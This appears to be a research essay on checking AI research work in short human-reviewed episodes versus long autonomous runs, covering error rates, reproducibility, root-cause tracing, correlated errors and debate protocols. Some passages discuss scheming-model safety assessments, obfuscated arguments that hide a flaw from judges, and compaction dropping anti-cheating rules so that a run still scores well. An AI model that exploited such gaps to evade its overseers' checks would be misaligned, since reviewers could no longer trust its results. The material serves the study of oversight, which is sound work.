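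A check multiplies the odds that a piece of work is wrong by m/(1 − w), so it helps only if it accepts wrong work less often than right work. The AI auditor that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested barely met this condition when it had only the final paper, and would have reduced a 5 percent error rate to 4.8 percent. With the code and logs, it would have reduced the rate to 1.6 percent, the same as the invented check above. But it would also have rejected 30 percent of sound work, so the AI would have needed about one and a half attempts per accepted step. The auditor's rates come from whole projects, so they only roughly indicate how it would do on single steps.

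How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If the two checks miss errors independently, the failure rate for the 16-step chain falls from 22 percent to 7 percent. But if the first check missed an error because nothing in the output reveals it, the second will miss it too, and in the extreme case the rate stays at 22 percent. Zhao and colleagues tested a language model as the checker and found that it treated naturally wrong answers differently from answers they had corrupted on purpose. A group that measures its miss rate by planting errors may therefore get the wrong figure for the errors its AI really makes.

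### When errors come together

The law assumes that the error rate is the same at every step and that each retry is a fresh draw. Neither assumption holds very well in practice. Zhao and colleagues found in their tests that error rates varied sharply from one point in a chain to another. For such cases, they prove a weaker result. Suppose that while a chain is still correct, the chance of an error at the next step always lies between two known values, whatever happened earlier. The expected cost then lies between the costs the law gives for those two values. In the example, with error rates from 2 to 10 percent, eight-step episodes would cost between 28 and 56, and the best length could be anywhere from about 4 to about 12 steps.

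Knowing only the average error rate gives no such guarantee. An AI that has misread a brief may well misread it again on later attempts. In the worst case, the episode doesn't pass until a person rewrites the brief, and the law's figure for the average number of attempts is far too low.

Errors also tend to follow other errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that language models make more mistakes when the preceding text contains their own earlier mistakes, and that larger models are no less prone to this. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar pattern in two sets of records of AI agents at work. One had 52 errors to predict across 78 coding sessions, and the other had 270 failures among 9,017 decisions. In both, a statistical model that included earlier errors predicted later ones better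 than a model that did not. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and it does not establish that one error caused the next, since a hard session can produce several errors for the same reason.

A single error is enough to ruin an episode, so clustering of errors within an episode matters less than one might expect. The right checking frequency depends on the chance of a first error. If errors come in bursts, the average error rate overstates that chance, and a group that uses the average in the formula will check too often.

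An error is more serious if it passes its check and goes into the next brief, where it can mislead the AI again. Short episodes help to some extent, because a new episode starts from its brief alone, while in a long session the AI still sees its old mistakes after a checkpoint. This advantage may be shrinking, though. Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier mistakes affected it less when it reasoned before answering, as the leading models now do.

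### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the law on GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps on numbers of up to 16 digits. At each step it multiplied the previous result by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. The researchers estimated an error rate of 4.9 percent per step from a separate set of chains, and they fixed their forecasts before the main test. They expected about 45 percent of chains to be correct without checks, and 51 of 100 were.

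They then compared episode lengths with a check counted as one, four or sixteen steps of work. In both the forecast and the measurements, it was best to check every four steps when a check counted as one step, every eight when it counted as four, and only at the end when it counted as sixteen. In a further trial, a decision rule fixed in advance led them to check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy failed once and used the equivalent of 25.2 steps on average, exactly as forecast.

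These results support the formula, but the checks were nearly ideal. A program combined the constants for a whole segment into one calculation and compared the answer with the model's. The three prices were only assigned in the accounts. An arithmetic chain also has one right answer at every step, so the tests confirm the trade-off between checking and redoing where the law's main assumptions roughly hold. To use the formula, a research group would first have to estimate its own error rate, and its record of rejected episodes will understate that rate if its checks miss many errors.

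A second experiment used chains of 16 school-competition mathematics problems, in which the answer to each problem fed into the next. When the model solved the problems one at a time, seeing only what it needed for each, and another call to the same model accepted or rejected every answer, all 70 chains were correct at every step. When the model solved the whole chain in a single call, 64 of the 70 were fully correct. When it worked step by step with the full history in view and no checker, 65 were.

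Working in checked steps used about two and a half times as much input text as the single call. The comparison also rests on only six failures in 70, though a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The successful arm differed from the others in both its checker and its shorter view of the past, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from checking. GPT-6 Astra already got more than nine in ten chains right without stopping, so any kind of check could add little on tasks of this length.

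### When people do the checking

When one step of an episode is wrong, people don't usually throw away the whole episode. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial AI agents on five tasks, including booking travel, editing an image and filling a shopping cart. Most followed the same cycle. They *confirmed* whether the final result was what they wanted. If it wasn't, they *diagnosed* the problem by reading the log from the beginning until they found the first wrong step, *corrected* the agent, and waited for it to *redo* the work from there. All 40 trials began with confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction. Compared with the checkpoint law, this cycle saves the good steps before the error but adds the time needed to find it.

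Zhou and colleagues built a scheduling model on this cycle. Suppose that a person has verified everything up to step i and will next look at step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m where the first error could have happened, and V(x) is the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step x. A program works backwards from the last step, choosing the best next check from each possible starting point. The error rate and the times can differ from step to step, so the checks need not be evenly spaced. In simulations of a 16-step task, the schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent was right 70 percent of the time or less, and only one, at the end, when it was right 99 percent of the time. When a few steps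 in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around them.

To test the schedules, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with checks where the model placed them. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54 percent, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. Each confirmation took 38 percent less time, since people had to think about only the latest steps.

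The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The agent made a mistake in every trial in the comparison, but at the accuracies Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would contain no mistake, and the extra checks would only add time to those. A researcher who does something else while the AI works would also gain much less from shorter waits, and might spend just as long checking. People spent 78 percent of each trial waiting for the agent, and the largest reduction, 22 percent, was in the time the agent took to redo work. Diagnosis took 17 percent less time, but people spent more time on confirmation overall.

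### Checking early

In the experiment, the effect of intermediate checks depended heavily on when the agent went wrong. They cut the time taken by about 29 percent when the error came early and by 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late.

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, give a separate reason to check early. If reviewers have to read the whole draft so far at every check, late checks take more work than early ones. They prove that, in this case, the best schedule for a fixed number of checks keeps the gaps between checks the same or lengthens them as the work goes on. When reviewing takes almost no work, roughly even spacing is best.

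In a test closer to research, language models wrote the related-work sections of 40 machine learning papers in ten stages, with three checks. Language models also reviewed and judged the drafts. Without any checks, the drafts scored 3.93 out of 10. Checks after stages 1, 4 and 9 raised the score to 5.06, and checks after stages 7, 8 and 9 raised it to 5.05 but required 60 percent more reading. Checks after each of the first three stages raised it to 4.86 with less than half the reading of the 1, 4 and 9 schedule. The differences in quality between schedules are too small to mean much, so the case for early checks here is mostly that they require less reading. The reviewer could also compare each draft with the paper's real related-work section, which a reviewer of new research could not do.

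### How far this carries over to research

Zhou and colleagues state that their model requires output that is clearly right or wrong. It also requires that once a person has verified a step, everything before it counts as correct. They had in mind long tasks made of similar actions, any of which might fail. The first requirement was sometimes not met even on everyday tasks. In two of the hotel-booking trials, people did not identify the agent's error because it was unclear whether a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport was a mistake.

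Parts of the honesty experiment fit this description well. Writing the full set of training examples is repetitive, a reviewer can compare each batch with the accepted first hundred, and a misunderstanding in the first batch will probably recur in the rest. A group could estimate an error rate after a few batches and set the length of its episodes accordingly. The definition of honesty has no error rate to estimate. A reviewer may accept it on Monday and, after seeing the scores on Thursday, reasonably decide it was the wrong definition.

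The two models fit the thirty rounds of trial and revision worst of all. In both, a failed step is wasted work, and the AI repeats the step until it gets it right. But a training method can score badly even when the AI has made no mistake, and the AI needs that score to decide what to try next.

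## Reproducing a result and tracing an error to its source

Checks miss some errors, and the group discovers them weeks later, when a colleague cannot get the same result or when work that relied on the result fails. The group then has to repeat the work to see whether the result still appears and, if it doesn't, find the step that went wrong. Short episodes should make both tasks easier because there is less work to repeat and search.

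### What a rerun has to hold fixed

A colleague can rerun the code an AI delivered to check whether it produces the reported numbers. They can also give the same task to a fresh copy of the AI to see how far the result depended on choices the first copy happened to make.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave AI agents a small machine learning task, which was to improve a working program that predicts which flights will leave late. Each program's score was the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. When the researchers reran some of the delivered programs, the scores matched the recorded ones to within about 0.0002. When they repeated the whole task 52 times with the same agent, model and settings, the scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than fifty times as large.

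To repeat an AI's work exactly, a group would have to hold six things fixed:

- the prompt, meaning every instruction and message the AI received;
- the version of the model;
- the tools, including the software around the model and any web search;
- the data;
- the random seeds, which are the starting numbers from which programs generate their random choices;
- the state of memory, meaning the notes, files and earlier conversation available to the AI.

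After a one-hour episode, a group can save most of what it needs to reproduce the result in one folder. Over a long run, each of these items is harder to hold fixed. The prompt grows as further messages arrive. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had an AI carry out five research projects of 6.5 to 11.7 active hours each. The AI received 19 messages after the opening instructions, mostly to restart it when it reached a usage limit. The model may change too. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) could use two OpenAI models only under undated names, so the models behind those names may have changed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that no team using a hosted model can hold it constant. The model is more likely to change during a three-day run than during a one-hour episode.

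Tools such as web search add further variation. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an AI drafted a research plan 30 times from the same document. The plans overlapped substantially but differed, perhaps partly because the AI retrieved different papers each time. The AI also generates some of its own data in a long run. If a rerun of the honesty experiment produces different training examples on Monday, everything the AI does on Tuesday uses different data. Fixing the random seeds in the training scripts removes only part of the randomness, because the language model also chooses its words partly at random. Bjarnason and colleagues, whose study Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe, found that coding agents' scores varied between runs even with this randomness set to zero.

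These differences accumulate over a run. If a fresh run has a 90 percent chance of making the same choice as the original at each step, it has a 73 percent chance of matching three choices in a row, but only a 4 percent chance of matching thirty. Findings should agree more often than that, because different choices can lead to the same finding.

### Memory in a long run

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its *context window*. In a long run, the software around the model handles this limit through *compaction*, in which a language model summarises the work so far and the AI continues from the summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now routine and usually happens well before the window is full, because models become less accurate as the text gets longer. *KVMem* (2026) explains that compaction permanently loses information because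 two different histories can produce the same summary, so the AI cannot tell from the summary which one happened. For example, "the third set of examples worked best" could summarise one training run or five.

In *The Agentic Researcher*, a guide to using AI for research, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) report that their AI kept experimental results only in its context window unless told otherwise, so compaction erased them. They now require a written report on every experiment, including failures, and a running list of open questions. The AI also saves a labelled version of its files after each experiment. It rereads all of this whenever its context is reset. Their longest session ran for more than 20 hours and covered over 40 experiments.

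Saving work to files may protect results better than it protects instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested three models on long tasks. For the two with the largest context windows, starting compaction earlier or later made no measurable difference to performance. But on one set of programming tasks, the first summary dropped an average of about a third of the rules against cheating, and further summaries dropped more. A run can therefore score well after losing some of the rules meant to make the score meaningful.

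Compaction can also damage the records that others would need for a rerun. In three of Fujimura's five runs, the AI after compaction mistook a message it had already answered for a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. The errors were tiny, and in one run the AI noticed and withdrew the extra entry. Fujimura could correct for them only because a separate program had also recorded the times.

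An episode begins with a brief and a set of files, so a colleague can give a fresh copy of the AI exactly the same starting point. The brief is a summary, though, and the researcher who writes it may leave out something important. This can happen at each of the eleven handovers between twelve episodes. But every brief stays on file word for word, and the researcher can paste the rules into each one unchanged.

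### How often repeated runs agree

Liu gave AI agents simulated investment returns and eight series of numbers that might predict them. The agents had to decide whether they could build a forecast that beat the historical average. Each agent ran three times on 40 of the datasets. Two runs on identical data reached different conclusions 12 percent of the time with Claude Opus 5.5, 15 percent with GPT-6.1 Sol and 20 percent with GPT-6.1 Terra. With a weaker open model, Qwen3-32B, all three runs agreed on only 12 of the 40 datasets. Runs can also agree and be wrong. When nothing in the data predicted returns, the four models still reported a forecast that beat the average in 16 to 44 percent of cases.

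Averages can hide this kind of variation. In *Unsatz* (2026), AI agents attempted the same discovery problems three times. Each agent solved about the same share of problems each time, but which problems it solved varied. The correlation between an agent's outcomes on the same problem was between 0.45 and 0.69, where 1 would mean it always solved or always failed a given problem.

Insights seem to recur less reliably than routine improvements. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an AI worked on several scientific machine learning problems four times each. Gains from ordinary engineering recurred in nearly every run, but on one problem the gain depended on a non-obvious change to the training objective, which the AI found in only two of the four runs. Such a finding can still be reliable. *Infinity Machine* (2026) warns that rerunning one of its AI research sessions will produce different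 proposals, but it publishes each solution with a program that verifies it, so a colleague can confirm the solution without repeating the search.

When runs disagree, one or two identifiable choices are often the cause. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents answer six questions about the same ten years of stock market data. On the growth of trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares accounted for 95 percent of the variance, and among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. On other questions, the most important single choice explained less of the variance, and on one it explained only 14 percent. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found in almost 5,000 runs that AI analysts often reached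 opposite conclusions from the same data. But when they gave the AIs one human team's documented method, the estimates clustered around that team's own.

Ending an episode just after an important choice should therefore make the rest of the work much easier to reproduce. Once the group in the honesty experiment has accepted a definition and a set of tests, two runs of the scoring episode should give nearly the same numbers. But none of these studies varied only the length of the work, so they do not show how much of the benefit comes from shortness itself.

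Fixing a choice makes reruns agree even if the choice was a bad one. Gao and Xiao warn that such convergence would replace a visible disagreement with a hidden dependence on whatever the AIs have in common. When they showed their agents the five top-rated reports, the estimates moved much closer together, largely because the agents imitated what they had read. A group can guard against this by running the first episode several times before approving anything. If five fresh copies of the AI propose five different definitions of honesty, the reviewer learns from a few short runs that the definition is still unsettled.

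Reruns of small tasks are cheap. A run of the flight task cost an estimated $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another that used the same model. Gao and Xiao's whole experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, or roughly $3.50 for each of the 450 times an agent did or revised an analysis. Repeating the long version of the honesty experiment would take another three days and about thirty more rounds of training, and the group would learn little from a single repetition about how much the results vary. With short episodes, the group can rerun only the part it doubts, as often as it needs to, starting from inputs it has already accepted.

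### Finding the step that went wrong

If a result doesn't hold up, the group needs to find the *root-cause step*, the earliest step that introduced the unrepaired error that caused the failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. The root-cause step was the one where an AI planning a trip first recorded the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. Later steps checked the budget several times and corrected a different mistake, but they all kept the wrong room price.

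Failed runs contain many mistakes that look as suspicious as the one that caused the failure. *TrajDebug* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counted 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or 7.62 per run. Only one error per run caused the failure, and the AI later repaired 62 percent of the others. The consequences of an error can also be easier to notice than the error itself, a problem that *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls *downstream contamination*. In one of its examples, an AI clicked a wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover, so someone looking for obvious trouble would find the failed recovery first.

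LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 failed runs in which people marked the root-cause step. The runs cover software repair, terminal work, travel planning, web browsing and customer services. They average 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps after the root cause. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to find the root-cause step using five existing methods, the best of which identified the exact step in 13.2 percent of runs. Their own method, which retrieves suspicious steps and compares them with earlier instructions, reached 24.1 percent. More capable models helped only a little. On a sample of 200 runs, the new method scored 27 percent with the original model and 31.5 percent with the best of the others.

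The same five methods scored 30 to 36 percent on Who&When, an older collection of 184 failed runs with a median length of 10 steps. Zhang and colleagues caution that this gap does not isolate the effect of length, because the two collections also differ in their tasks and in how the agents were organised. A random guess is also more likely to be right on a short run, with a one in ten chance on a 10-step run and less than a one in a hundred chance on a run of 145 steps, the median in LongRCA Bench.

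Within LongRCA Bench, accuracy by length looks like this:

| Steps in the run | Number of runs | Best existing method (%) | New method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 290 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| 64–129 | 211 | 11.4 | 18.5 |
| 130–172 | 212 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| 173–220 | 215 | 7.9 | 18.6 |
| 221–728 | 212 | 6.1 | 23.6 |

Both methods do much better on the shortest runs, but the new method doesn't get steadily worse beyond about 60 steps. If length were the cause, halving a 400-step run would do little to make errors easier to trace, and episodes would have to be quite short to make a difference. But the web and customer service runs average under 60 steps and the other three kinds average over 160, so the shortest group probably consists largely of different tasks from the longer groups.

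People find this difficult too. Two annotators independently marking the same run in LongRCA Bench chose exactly the same step only 40.3 percent of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1 percent of the time. Experts settled the disagreements afterwards, but some of the methods' low accuracy must reflect real doubt about where an error began. Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed more often, scoring 0.91 on runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

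Later methods have raised the scores on short runs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 52.7 percent on Who&When by mapping which steps used the output of which others. It also reached 80.3 percent on part of Who&When Pro, a collection of mostly very short runs with deliberately inserted errors. Such gains may not carry over to long runs. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scored 46.0 and 29.1 percent on the two halves of Who&When with a similar approach. When Zhang and colleagues tried the *FALAT* method on LongRCA Bench with a different language model, it found the right step only 2.8 percent of the time.

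### What a boundary saves

Episode boundaries limit how many steps anyone has to search for an error. Suppose a failed run has 156 steps, and the group could have done the same work as twelve episodes of 13 steps each. The error is equally likely to be at any step, reading a step takes two minutes, and the reader recognises the error on reaching it. Someone who reads the full log from the beginning, as most people did in Zhou and colleagues' study, reads 78.5 steps on average, which takes 157 minutes.

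With boundaries between episodes, the reader can start by checking the accepted result of the sixth episode. If it is wrong, the error is in the first six episodes, and otherwise it is in the last six. Halving the remaining episodes in the same way finds the one with the error after 3.7 checks on average. At ten minutes a check, that takes 37 minutes. Finding the step within the episode takes another 14, for a total of 51 minutes, about a third of the time needed without boundaries.

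Halving works because the end of each episode has a finished result that a person can judge. The middle of an uncut log usually contains half-finished work. This may be why the halving method that Zhang and colleagues tested on whole logs found the right step in 3.4 percent of runs, compared with 7.6 percent for reading the entire log at once.

The example is optimistic, since this error has already passed at least one check. If each look at a wrong result has a 30 percent chance of missing the fault, the search ends in the right episode only about 58 percent of the time. Knowing how the work failed should make the fault easier to spot than it was the first time, but it is hard to say how much easier. The eleven extra checks at the episode boundaries also take 220 minutes, at the 20 minutes of fixed time per check assumed earlier, while each traced failure saves 106 minutes. Easier tracing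 alone would make up for the time spent on the checks only if the group had to trace more than two failures in the same experiment.

Boundaries between episodes also leave a record of who approved what, and why. Suppose that a month after the honesty experiment, someone discovers that the training examples overlap with the test questions. The file for the fifth episode shows who accepted the search for overlap, and that the search looked only for exact matches. The later briefs show which episodes used the faulty examples, so the group knows which results to withdraw. The log of a long run may well contain the same search, but it would be listed among several thousand other actions, with no record of anyone approving it.

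### When the brief is at fault

If an instruction already contains an error and the AI that receives it carries it out without repairing the error, Zhang and colleagues count the instruction as the root-cause step. They count the recipient's work as the root cause only if it departed from the instruction or added an error of its own. In one run, for example, an AI told another to write new code that reads a program's output but didn't tell it to connect that code to the function that needed it, so the fault lay in the instruction.

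Faulty instructions seem to be a common source of error. In a separate analysis of 80 software and terminal runs with recorded instructions from one agent to another, Zhang and colleagues traced the root cause to an instruction in 41. Those instructions came from AIs, and people may make fewer such mistakes or different ones. But in a group that works in short episodes, a person writes every brief, so if the fifth brief asks only for exact matches and the AI finds none, the researcher who wrote it made the error. Writing twelve briefs also gives that researcher more chances to make a mistake than writing one.

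A brief can mislead without containing anything false. In another of Liu's experiments, adding one sentence about earlier research changed how often the AI reported that it could beat the average. With Claude Opus 5.5, the rate was 32 percent when the sentence was sceptical, 46 percent with no such sentence and 61 percent when it was optimistic. Bertran and colleagues saw shifts of 34 to 66 percentage points between their most sceptical instructions and ones that openly encouraged the AI to search for a supporting result. They argue that researchers should publish their exact prompts along with their code and data. This is easy with short episodes because the briefs are already on file, and a colleague who suspects the wording can change a sentence and rerun the episode.

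### Good records for long runs

Careful records can give a long run some of the same benefits. In Fujimura's system, the AI saved its plans before running the experiments, added to its records without overwriting them, and linked each claim to its evidence. It also supplied a single command that regenerated every reported number without using an AI. A model from another company reviewed the first draft from each of the five runs and reproduced the reported numbers every time. The reviews took between 20 and 73 minutes.

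The reviewer used the same records to find an error that could not be seen from the numbers alone. In one run, the AI had planned control tests with scrambled data and written a rule for interpreting them. The scrambled data produced effects as large as the real data did, but the draft's abstract presented the effect without applying the rule. The reviewer caught the omission because the dated plan was on file, and the AI withdrew the claim.

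Zimmer and colleagues save a version after every experiment, so a reader can go back through the versions to find where a result changed. They also require the AI to change only one thing per experiment, so a jump in the score usually has one possible cause. Records of which earlier outputs each step used would also help. Deng and colleagues had a language model reconstruct these links afterwards, and their method became less accurate when they left out the links that showed how errors spread. The AI could record the links during a long run, which should be more reliable than reconstructing them later.

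With all of this in place, finding an error in a long run need not involve searching much more work than it would with short episodes. But no person would have judged the work along the way. A version saved on the second night shows what the files contained then, but the only account of what they were supposed to contain is the AI's own.

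## Errors that appear when checked pieces are joined

With short episodes, a person has approved every piece of the work, but the group still has to join the pieces into a conclusion. That conclusion can be wrong even if every piece was rightly approved. This is the most serious objection to the claim that easier checking makes up for lost output, because better checks on the pieces would not catch such an error.

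Suppose false statements fell by a third in the honesty experiment. Before training, the model answered all 90 test questions and got 30 wrong. Afterwards it declined 30 questions and got 20 of the other 60 wrong. The count in the scoring episode was correct, and the definition that the group accepted on Monday allowed the model to decline. But a third of the model's answers are still false, as before. Whether the model has become more honest depends on what the group meant by "more honest", and nobody had to settle that in any single episode.

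### Correct studies, wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI researchers gather evidence about whether the next AI model is safe to deploy. The evidence goes into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. Even if no AI sabotages the research, the assessment can fail in two ways. In an *output-level failure*, a study contains a mistake that its reviewers missed. In an *aggregation-level failure*, every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, but whoever combines them misjudges how those uncertainties are related. For example, ten papers that each give some evidence against scheming might together make it look very unlikely, if they are independent. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, an error in that theory would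 undermine all of them at once.

Short episodes help with output-level failures. They do nothing directly about aggregation, and they give the group more pieces to aggregate.

Separate successes can also fail to support the broader claim that people want to make. Chen and colleagues had an AI researcher train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which came close to the released model's alignment scores with only about 2,400 training examples. They caution that this result does not directly apply to alignment overall, because they treated and measured only ten kinds of failure. Someone who received ten separate reports of success would have to notice that limit without being told.

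In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. They do not measure how often aggregation goes wrong.

### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Research done by people also fails in both ways. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI research to do worse, and short episodes affect each reason differently.

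The volume of AI research increases both the total number of errors and the pressure on reviewers to hurry. Limiting episode length eases both problems, since it reduces output and has a person review every piece. But it can complicate the final assessment, because 20 long reports have 190 pairs that might share a weakness, while 200 short ones have 19,900.

AIs may also make mistakes that no person would make. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer is more likely to notice that name among five files than among several hundred. Shorter work helps less when the model can pick up clues that a reviewer would never think to look for.

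Cutting an argument into steps helps if the reviewer can understand each step. Some arguments may rely on concepts that people do not have, and the reviewer must then reject the steps or take them on trust, however short they are.

Developers train AIs partly on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Episode length makes little difference to this problem, because the training happens before the group writes its first brief. Short episodes could make the problem worse if the group used its own decisions to accept or reject work as training data, because each experiment would then supply a dozen approvals to optimise for. They could also make the training more accurate, if people judge the small pieces well.

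Short episodes seem more likely to aggravate correlated errors than any other source of error in joined work, because five episodes return five reports that look like separate opinions, while one long run returns a single report. Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so they may make the same mistakes. Errors also overlap a good deal between different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Some of this overlap may come from tempting wrong options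 that would also mislead people. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer, which is a problem for a group that runs many copies of the best model.

### Five studies that agree

Suppose five short studies test whether the training made the model more honest. Each has a 10 percent chance of giving the wrong answer, and all five give a positive result. The reader had no view beforehand.

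If five studies are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, and the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent. The odds that their shared answer is right are therefore 59,049 to 1. If instead all five use the same measurement, and every error comes from a flaw in it, they are all right 90 percent of the time and all wrong 10 percent of the time, so the odds are 9 to 1, the same as after the first study.

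Most real cases lie in between. Let c be the chance that the shared measurement is flawed, in which case all five studies are wrong. Otherwise each errs independently with probability x, chosen so that each study's total chance of error stays at 10 percent:

c + (1 − c) × x = 0.1

| Chance that the shared measurement is flawed (c) | Chance that the answer is wrong when all five agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0017% |
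| 1% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 10% |

A 1 percent chance of a shared flaw makes the conclusion nearly a thousand times as likely to be wrong. If twenty such studies all supported the conclusion, the chance of error would rise to 6.4 percent. Twenty studies with independent errors would rarely be unanimous, so unanimity is evidence of a shared flaw.

The effect reverses when a conclusion needs every piece to be right, as the final result depends on both the training script and the scoring. Five independent pieces then contain at least one error 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for five pieces that are either all right or all wrong. The checkpoint law's assumption of independence is therefore cautious for a chain of steps, but dangerous when a group counts agreement as support.

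For numerical estimates, Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a formula for what overlapping reports are worth. If the errors follow a normal distribution and every pair has correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho), m reports carry as much information as

m / (1 + ρ × (m − 1))

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five studies are worth 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than two.

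Bara tested the effect by having a small language model read invented company memos and estimate revenue. When 32 reports came from the same memo and the calculation treated them as independent, ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95 percent of the time did so only 26 percent of the time. When 16 reports each came from a different memo, the ranges contained it 93 percent of the time. People also tend to treat related reports as independent, according to a 2019 experiment by Enke and Zimmermann that Bara cites.

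A careful reader cannot always correct for this, because the reports may not show where they came from. If two sources are each right 70 percent of the time and agree, the answer has an 84 percent chance of being right if the sources are independent and 70 percent if one copied the other. Bara proves that no rule based on the reports alone can be right in both cases. Short episodes help here because the briefs on file show which tests, data and definitions each result used, though not the habits that copies of a model share.

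Telling an AI to count each source only once is not a reliable remedy for double counting, because someone still has to estimate how far the evidence overlaps. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models several reports from each of two sources and compared their answers with the exact probability. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their answers got worse. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent, but improved them when the reports were copies.

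Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the number of pieces instead. An AI would periodically run a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of work, and people would check those studies. Picking the most important existing papers is easier, but people then have to trust whoever picks them.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

Sometimes a group has good reason to think a conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty piece. Researchers found an extreme form of this in *debate*, a proposed way of supervising AIs in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and break the question into smaller ones until a person can judge. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes *obfuscated arguments*, which both debaters know are flawed, though neither can say where.

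A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims it has none, and argues in two steps that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one step is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as not, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater can split each of them in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, only one of them false. A judge who examines 20 at random has about a 2 percent chance of picking the false one. In trials with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano concluded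 that they could build hard-to-spot arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying.

They conclude that people can trust a long argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless it has many flaws. People can reopen twelve episodes one by one, but not the thousands in a large research programme. An AI trained for approval could, without being dishonest, produce long chains of plausible steps and not know which of them is wrong.

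### The prover-estimator reply

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and in the last round a person judges. The prover gains if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's errors and loses if it doesn't, and the stakes rise each round.

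Suppose the prover's argument has one false subclaim among ten, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. A second such split reduces the error to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ (a different use of the letter) if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. If twelve steps must all be right, ρ is 12, so a 2 percent chance of error in each step allows up to a 24 percent chance of error in the conclusion. For a majority verdict from five studies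 that all agree, ρ is only 5/3, so a 10 percent chance of error in each study allows up to a 17 percent chance of error in the verdict.

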